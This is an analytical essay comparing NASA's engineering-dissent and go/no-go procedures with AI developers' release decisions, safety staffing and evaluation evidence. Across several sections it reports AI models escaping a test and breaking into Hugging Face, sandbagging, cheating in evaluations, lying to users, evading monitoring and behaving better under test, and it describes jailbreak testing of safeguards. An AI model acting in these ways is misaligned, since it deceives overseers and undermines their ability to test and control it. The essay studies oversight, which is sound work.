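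There may have been no dispute. If there was one, some staff may have wanted a public release, while others may have thought that giving the model to about 50 outside organisations was already too risky. NASA's formal dissent process would serve both groups, because an employee can use it to oppose a decision to wait as well as a decision to go ahead.

The episode is evidence that a developer can hold back a profitable release without an independent veto. Anthropic's executives held back a model that many customers would have paid for. But the restriction may have cost Anthropic less than it seems, because the company could still use the model itself, and the news that it was too dangerous for the public also advertised its abilities.

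A fuller record would have been most useful in June, when Anthropic cited new safeguards to justify the public release of Fable 5. If the company had published in April its conditions for wider access, readers could have checked whether the safeguards met them. NASA attached such conditions to its approval of Artemis II.

### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but the two sides agree that senior people in existing teams are now each responsible for one kind of danger. OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and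 chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement because, as TNW points out, warnings can pile up unread in a central risk team, while specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the problem. But no single team now sees all the dangers together, and the specialists may end up judging projects they work on, as the NASA engineers did in Dulac and colleagues' study. Reporting to the head of safety should protect them somewhat, but how much depends on who sets her budget and who can remove her.

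OpenAI made the change weeks after its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for computer attacks. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, which shows that it could still restrain itself without the old team. It did not disclose who made that decision.

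OpenAI had already tried something close to separate funding in 2023, when it promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. A promised budget does little to protect a safety team if the company can withhold it or close the team.

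Turnover in OpenAI's safety teams has been high too. TNW reports that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and that the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, OpenAI also lost its alignment lead, John Schulman, and its safety lead, Lilian Weng, in the second half of 2024. Scandinaro ran Preparedness for about five months, whereas directors of Naval Reactors serve for at least eight years.

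### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

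OpenAI wrote of the three researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It gave no details of what any of the three had done.

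The researchers replied in posts online and in a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. The letter, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, covers each of them in turn:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person and never in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.
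- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to inspection. By the letter's account he discussed this with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

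All three denied being the source of a September press report about Astra's design. They also mentioned a rumour inside the company about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody had ever raised with them.

The two sides disagree mainly about the rules. OpenAI called its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues said the conduct in question had been normal a month earlier. Dated copies of the policies and the relevant messages might settle much of the disagreement, but employers often have legal reasons not to discuss individual staff. The public evidence is consistent with OpenAI punishing a genuine breach, using one as a pretext, or some of each.

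Moving the three into a separately funded safety office would probably not have saved their jobs. Korbak said he lost his at a meeting with the head of safety, so the decision seems to have involved the safety side of the company. A right of named dissent would have helped only a little more, because the complaint against them concerned sensitive information, and such a right would not permit them to share secrets. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, because it does not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

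A more useful protection would be a rule that a developer can dismiss employees who work with outside evaluators only for written reasons, after a review by the board's safety committee. If OpenAI's evidence was good, this review would have made its account much more credible. Without one, employees who cannot tell what the three did wrong have good reason to avoid METR altogether. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups.

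OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, reportedly over a leak. He had earlier sent the board a memo about the company's weak protection against espionage, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner claims he received an official warning for sending it. In this case too, the company treated as a confidentiality matter what the researcher considered a safety issue.

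In the October letter, the three also mentioned a specific model, Astra. They urged OpenAI and its rivals not to go ahead with changes that make models' reasoning harder to monitor, and Korbak had investigated why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A month earlier, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had asked OpenAI why it deployed Astra after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring.

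### METR's disagreement with Anthropic's August risk report

The best-documented dispute concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for releases because faster research brings dangerous abilities sooner and leaves less time to build safeguards. The key threshold in the dispute was a twofold speedup, at which a developer would make a year's normal progress in six months.

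In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

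The gap between 1.97 and 2 is too small to mean much. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, which would be very precise for something so hard to measure, the chance that the true figure is above 2 would be about 44%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but "not yet" would still imply far more certainty than the estimate supports.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It disagreed about whether the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and found it plausible that they already had. A similar disagreement would arise at NASA if everybody agreed that the next flight was safe enough, but an engineer wanted a fault classed as an anomaly. The Columbia board's account of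 the foam strikes shows why that kind of objection deserves attention.

Readers cannot fully follow the disagreement because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's wider assessment of the company's research speed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Publishing it might not have settled the disagreement, but it would have let other experts join in.

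A contract's terms are a poor guide to how much a company will remove from a review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a lighter review of a different part of the same report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. Anthropic removed much more from the later assessment, which drew on extensive internal data about research speed that a rival could have used.

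The public does not know who chose the firmer wording for the August report. The executives, directors and trustees with power over the decision received the more candid version. In 1986, the doubts at Morton Thiokol never reached the officials who decided to launch. Here the doubts did not reach the public, which is less dangerous but still a problem if a company wants outsiders to check its work.

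METR already has much of what NASA gives its technical authorities. It doesn't depend on Anthropic for its pay, and it could record its disagreement publicly under its own name. But it has no power to withhold concurrence. Its review corrected the public impression of the August report by November, but could not delay anything Anthropic did in the meantime.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

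On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

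OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees were debating a proposal to reserve the most capable models for use inside the companies, and Anthropic's spokesperson responded to it by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

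Anthropic's point about internal use is correct, and it affects when a go/no-go decision should come. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released to the public, so a safety official who could object only to public release would have had no say before that incident. The official would also need to concur in internal release, and perhaps in the start of risky tests.

Two dozen sources, though a lot for a news story, cannot show how common the doubts are. If the two companies had 8,000 employees between them and 2% shared the concern, that would be 160 people, and a determined reporter could probably find 25 of them. The reporter could certainly find 25 if half the staff were worried. The sources were also anonymous and included people outside the companies.

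Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Concern about the speed of development therefore extends well beyond a few dissidents, though signing the petition doesn't amount to objecting to a particular model. At Anthropic, a researcher resigned publicly in September and warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). A senior colleague publicly agreed.

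A formal dissent procedure would turn some of this general worry into claims that somebody has to answer. An employee would have to identify the model and the test, and explain why the result made a release unsafe. Many of the doubts Mills describes might not meet that requirement, because it is hard to prove that a model will deceive its overseers in future. But if 40 people filed objections about the same failed containment test, the board would find them harder to ignore than an anonymous quote.

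Six days after the story appeared, Anthropic announced its pause in the general release of new advanced models. The staff doubts may have contributed, or the executives may already have reached the same view. Without a dated record of who argued for the pause, outsiders cannot tell whether dissent at Anthropic affects its decisions.

### What NASA's arrangements would have changed

The table gives a rough judgement of what each feature of NASA's process might have changed in these disputes. One of the listed features, a public record of overrulings, goes further than NASA's own rules.

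| Case | Separate funding | Protected named dissent | Public record of overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Nothing, since Microsoft bypassed the safety board | Little before the test, though staff who knew could have told the directors formally | Little, unless it also listed approvals and so revealed the missing one |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably nothing, since Anthropic held back anyway | Unknown, since no dispute is public | Would have shown whether anyone had objected, and why |
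| Preparedness team | A good deal, if OpenAI could not withdraw the money alone | Staff could have contested the reorganisation | OpenAI would have had to answer any formal objection |
| October dismissals | Little | Some, if it included outside review of dismissals | Little, since no overruled objection is known |
| August risk report | Little, since METR was already independent | Little for METR, more for any employee who disliked the wording | Might have shown who settled the wording, if an employee had objected |
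| Doubts about unreleased models | Some, for staff worried about their careers | A great deal | A great deal, since it would show whether executives had dismissed specific warnings |

Separate funding looks weakest in the table, partly because its main benefit, letting a safety team keep its staff and computing power year after year, rarely makes the news. Superalignment did make the news, and the problem there was that OpenAI controlled the money it had promised the team.

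A public record of overruled objections could backfire, even though it looks more useful. If every formal objection will be published, managers have a reason to talk people out of making one, much as NASA avoided declaring a mishap on Starliner. Staff may also hesitate to sign a document that a future employer will read. Some objections would describe weaknesses that criminals could exploit.

A developer could reduce these problems by publishing less about each case. After a release, it could report the number of formal objections from staff, the general subject of each and the seniority of whoever settled it, giving names only if the objector agreed. An outside body such as METR could read the full file and confirm the count. A long run of risky releases with no objections would then deserve suspicion, as a lack of dissent does at Naval Reactors.

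## Test evidence when danger leaves no physical trace

NASA's engineers could usually bring film or damaged hardware to a meeting, although this evidence did not always help them. Employees who doubt that an AI model is safe often have no comparable evidence.

### Seals, foam and thrusters

The shuttle's boosters fell into the Atlantic after each launch, and crews towed them back so engineers could take the joints apart. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals or blown soot past them. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident compared this damage with the temperature at launch. All four flights with seals at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damage, against three of the 20 warmer flights. If cold made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones.

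On the conference call the night before Challenger's launch, people looked only at flights with O-ring damage. One of those had launched at 75°F (24°C), and the link between cold and damage was hard to see among those flights alone. The engineers' best evidence for that link included the warm flights without damage.

Foam loss also left a record. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster and left a dent about 3 inches (8 cm) deep. After the accident, testers fired a block of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) across, which ended most of the argument about whether foam could break a wing.

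With Starliner, engineers had less to examine because the thrusters that failed on the way to the station were on a section that burned up during re-entry. NASA ran a thruster of the same type at its White Sands site in New Mexico, where heat deformed a small Teflon seal enough to restrict the flow of propellant. The engineers could not confirm that the same thing had happened in orbit. They were still looking for the root cause in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* reports that NASA now plans to test the fixes on an uncrewed flight in December or January.

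### How a limit turns worry into a no-go

Evidence is most useful to an objector if everyone has already agreed what it means. On 3 September 2022, NASA was fuelling the rocket for Artemis I when hydrogen leaked from a connection. Hydrogen can burn in air at a concentration of about 4%, and NASA had set that as its limit around the connection. Sensors measured two to three times that limit. After engineers failed to stop the leak, the launch director called off the attempt without anyone having to prove that the rocket would catch fire.

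A launch commit criterion like this one lets people settle the argument before any particular launch depends on the answer. It works only if they trust the instrument and commit, before seeing the reading, to stop if it falls outside the limit. The limit must also be based on testing. Michael O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, says testers begin in the conditions where they trust an aircraft's design most, then move outwards in small steps. Their results set the limits for ordinary pilots. He thinks it is much harder to set such limits for an AI system, because the same input can produce different outputs and the system may change.

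In 1986 Thiokol's engineers did not propose a minimum launch temperature of 53°F until the eve of a launch. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, complained that this was a bad time to invent new launch commit criteria. His objection to the procedure was reasonable, but the evidence for some limit had been available for a year, since the launch at 53°F had produced some of the worst soot on record.

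### Physical warnings that people explained away

Both shuttle accidents followed physical warnings, so a visible trace is not enough to prevent an accident. The forum essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* recounts how NASA gradually reclassified the eroded seals from an anomaly to an acceptable risk. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers with access to the same seals put it at about 1 in 100. NASA did not even classify the dent made by foam in October 2002 as an in-flight anomaly.

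While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam might have penetrated the heat-resistant tiles, and it predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted the result because Crater usually overestimated damage, but testers had calibrated it on pieces hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the wing. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it relies on a test well outside the range in which anyone has checked it.

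Physical evidence therefore gives rockets a smaller advantage over AI models than it first seems. It gave NASA's objectors something specific to argue about and let investigators prove afterwards who had been right, but it did not force managers to stop.

### Capability evaluations

METR's best-known capability evaluation measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. METR times people on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The task set METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every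 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions, better tools or another attempt might have changed the result. Even with perfect testing, a model that failed all 31 of the longest tasks could still succeed on up to about 9% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

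A developer that wants to release a model usually needs to show that the model *cannot* do something dangerous, which requires tests that the model fails. As models improve, they pass nearly all of the existing tests, so those tests reveal little about the limits of the models' abilities. Harder tests are expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of their time, before anyone had tested a model.

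Kinniment and colleagues add in their full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and several analyses show how. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that increasing a horizon by the same multiple is not equally hard at every length. For these systems, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

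The trend looks more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. But if METR's human times were consistently wrong by as much as people differ from one another, a model's horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. NASA's hydrogen limit would have been of little use with a sensor that inaccurate. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, so a developer that set a limit in hours might act four months too early or too late.

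Some abilities are hard to score on any clear scale. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models did reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A reviewer could reasonably cite such scores in objecting to a release, but a colleague could, with good reason, score the same work differently.

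Test performance may also fail to carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's benchmark with the companies' own data on real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times longer than in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than in Google's. Anyone who cites a long time horizon as grounds for a no-go can expect this objection. The objection is weaker if the dangerous task is itself well defined and checkable, as breaking into a computer often is.

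### Attacks on safeguards

Testers also attack a model's safeguards to see whether they hold. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after studying more than 30 frontier systems over two years. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an increase of about 40-fold, according to the UK government. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

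A successful attack is strong evidence because a colleague can quickly repeat it, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these attackers did not succeed in the time they had. AISI's improvement is real, but however long a jailbreak takes to find, once someone posts it online the next attacker may need only minutes to use it.

Hours of expert effort would still be a reasonable release criterion. A developer could commit to delaying a public release if a team of a stated size and skill finds a universal jailbreak within, say, 40 hours. If the team found one in six hours, the safety lead would not have to argue about whether the result justified a delay.

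### Tests of how a model behaves

Behavioural tests look for what a model tends to do, such as deceiving its users or cheating. A model might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging and which could make those tests unreliable. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR looked for sandbagging by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, but that part of the evidence depends on OpenAI's honesty.

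A controlled trial gives a better idea of how far to trust a clean result. In a study that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team, which was not told which ones these were, tried ten detection methods but could not reliably distinguish them from the others. Training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models to full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

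Catching a model misbehaving is therefore strong evidence, because the log shows what the model did and several people can read it. A clean result is weak evidence unless the testers have shown that their method catches models known to misbehave. Even then, the method might miss a model that misbehaves in some other way. The basis for such tests may be getting worse, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

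Developers can also undermine their own evidence. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* points out that Anthropic, short of time, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating the same model. Anthropic disclosed this in February 2026 and acknowledged the risk. The essay compares it to the eroded seals, another known problem that people decided to live with. The comparison goes a little too far, because the seals were damaged, whereas nobody has shown that the model tampered with anything. An engineer could still object to the model's role and ask a separate team to check the code.

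### Studies of people using a model

The danger of a release depends partly on what people can do with the model, which evaluators can test directly by watching people use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Participants using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

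Random assignment matters because otherwise the better programmers might have chosen the better model. The comparison with an older model measures what the new one adds. But this was a small trial of a method, on one harmless task. It provides good evidence that Fable 5 speeds up this kind of work, but almost none about weapons. Researchers cannot ask novices to make a real pathogen, so they have to use safe substitutes, and people can dispute how well those match the danger.

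A study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure, from 10% to 20%. A trial with 50 people in each group would miss that difference more than two-thirds of the time, and researchers would need about 200 in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. A developer that ran the smaller trial could truthfully report no significant effect. A safety lead would be right not to concur on the basis of that result.

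### AI dangers that do leave evidence

AI objectors can have more than suspicions. If a model writes a program that breaks into a web browser, an engineer can run the program on a clean copy of the browser and see whether it works. Anthropic had this kind of evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's models broke into a real company, Hugging Face. A working exploit is in one way better evidence than an eroded seal, because the exploit already does the harmful thing, whereas engineers had to estimate whether the seal would fail.

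Another advantage of models is that testers can copy them. NASA could fly the shuttle only a few times a year, but a developer can put 10,000 dangerous requests to a model over a weekend. If none gets a harmful answer, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers to such requests is below about 0.03%. It can then change one filter and repeat the test. It can also keep the exact version involved in an incident and test it for years, whereas NASA no longer has Starliner's failed thrusters.

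These numbers can be falsely reassuring. A rate of 0.03% would still allow 3,000 harmful answers in 10 million requests. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those real attackers will send. If the model can recognise a test and behaves better during one, the 10,000 results understate the danger, and running another 10,000 tests would not correct this. Repeated testing works best for dangers that do not depend on whether the model can tell testers from real users.

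### Objections that could meet NASA's standard

An objection would easily meet NASA's demand for a "clear and sound rationale" if it were based on a failure that others can reproduce, such as a working exploit, a jailbreak found in less than an agreed time, or a log of the model reading files it had no permission to open. A large difference in a well-run study of people would probably also qualify, though the developer might argue that the task was unrealistic.

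An objection to the tests themselves can be just as sound. Suppose a developer justifies a release by stating that its model cannot replace a rare expert, but the model passed 19 of the 20 tasks meant to test this. The safety lead can object that a test the model nearly always passes cannot support that statement, without having to prove that the model can replace the expert. Anyone can check the objection against the developer's own records.

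The effect of such an objection depends on whether safety or danger has to be proved. According to Space Daily's *Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore launched aboard Boeing’s Starliner in June 2024* (2026), NASA treated unresolved thruster behaviour as sufficient reason to keep the crew off Starliner. Under that rule, a gap in the evidence is a reason to hold. If the objector has to prove danger instead, the same gap leads at most to a request for more testing, which a busy manager can decline.

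The hardest objection to support is that a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Someone who has seen the model's reasoning refer to a test, or its behaviour change when testers made the setting more realistic, can make a specific case. Without such evidence the objection is only a theory, and it would probably be rejected as vague under NASA's procedure, even though it might be true. A developer could make the theory testable by giving its safety lead the power to order a particular test before a release and setting aside computing time for it in advance.

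## Expert disagreement about how dangerous AI models are

Experts disagree a great deal about how dangerous AI models are, and they are often arguing about different questions. Some dispute whether a hazard exists, such as whether a model could hide its abilities from testers. Others accept that it exists but dispute how likely it is to cause serious harm. Experts who agree on the likelihood may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Tests can help answer the first two questions, but they cannot determine how much risk to accept.

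In the 2006 dispute over the shuttle flight STS-121, everyone accepted that foam could destroy a shuttle, but officials disagreed about how likely that was and who had the authority to accept the risk. More foam tests might have changed the estimated likelihood, but they could not have settled who had that authority.

### What the surveys asked

The most recent figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts chosen for it, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's answers from May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could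 revise their own.

Two older surveys drew on a wider pool of people who had published AI research. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from the summer of 2024, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) uses answers from October 2023.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
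|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Members of the expert panel | Not in the institute's summary | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years? | By 2050, a median of 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 experts | 20% of the 826 invitations they could track | How likely is each of 24 AI risks to do catastrophic harm by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses? | A mean of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
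| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 researchers | About 4% | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 15% | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Half said 5% or more |

The results look contradictory mainly because the questions differ. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave their highest average estimate, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. But the institute's definition required about 800 million deaths, while Saeri and colleagues' required a million deaths or a cost of $100 billion. When the institute asked about an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of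 damage, its experts' median estimate was 62% by 2050.

The choice between mean and median matters too. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. Saeri and colleagues reported means, and found sharp disagreement among their experts about the probability of catastrophe. The 95% confidence interval around their highest figure, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of individual answers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project with 22 forecasters and specialists. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

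O'Donovan and colleagues use their 3% figure to push back against talk of existential risk. It does show that most of their respondents were more concerned about something else. But a researcher who worries most about jobs may also think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity, so the figure does not contradict the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that the 2023 survey hides how uncertain researchers are by asking for a probability, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the question was framed.

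Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. In 2023, half of the 15% who replied gave a figure of 5% or more. Depending on what the others thought, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, and Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce and measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defending the 2023 survey rightly notes that the 2024 survey had a much lower response rate. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do.

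These surveys are good evidence that severe harm from AI is a mainstream concern and that experts disagree about its probability. They are almost no help in judging a particular release, because the questions cover the whole industry over years or decades. A safety lead could accept the panel's 0.3% estimate and still believe that next week's model is far more dangerous than most.

### Serious concern and the case for bottlenecks

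People who are seriously worried often point out that a company trains a model first and finds out afterwards what it can do. One expert consulted by Saeri and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers scale models up, which makes them hard to predict or control even with safety measures. A developer that slows down to add protections also carries the whole burden itself, even though everyone benefits. Both optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

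Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has described cases in which current AI systems appear to knowingly lie to their users, according to Prospect. If a model can deceive its testers, its developer may learn of a danger only after release.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, for example, however quickly an AI system discovers it. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI with electricity and the internet.

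Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on long, open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The team still takes seriously the prospect of AI automating its own research, and plans to repeat the tests with better models.

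Their disagreement with the more worried camp is therefore mostly about how likely harm is and how to prevent it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would put more effort into making society resilient and treat making models behave as one defence among several. On this view, stopping one company's release achieves less than supporters of blocking releases hope.

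The argument from bottlenecks is strong for benefits that need the cooperation of hospitals, courts or regulators, but weaker for deliberate attacks. A criminal who uses a model to break into a power company needs no regulator's approval, while the company may take months to repair its software. In such cases slow institutions add to the danger, and delaying a model's release gives defenders time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their position is compatible with a go/no-go decision for models that mainly help attackers.

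The two camps can at least agree on what to measure. Narayanan is one of many co-authors of the paper that launched the expert panel, which aims to replace bold claims with forecasts that can be proven wrong.

### NASA's own estimates were far apart

The shuttle's record suggests that the dangers of rockets were not settled for NASA's officials either. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, drew attention to the gap between managers' and engineers' estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a launch, which were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose one. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, more than the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups on AI.

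In 2011, NASA's safety analysts recalculated the risk on the early shuttle flights using what the agency had learned since. They put it at about 1 in 10 per flight, and estimated that it had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the time the programme ended that year. If they were right, even the worried engineers had underestimated the early risk by a factor of ten, and the managers by a factor of 10,000.

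The flight record could not have settled the disagreement at the time. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is about 0.8% if the risk per flight is 1 in 10 (0.9^24 × 0.1), and also about 0.8% if the risk is 1 in 100. The managers' figure makes that record about 800 times less likely.

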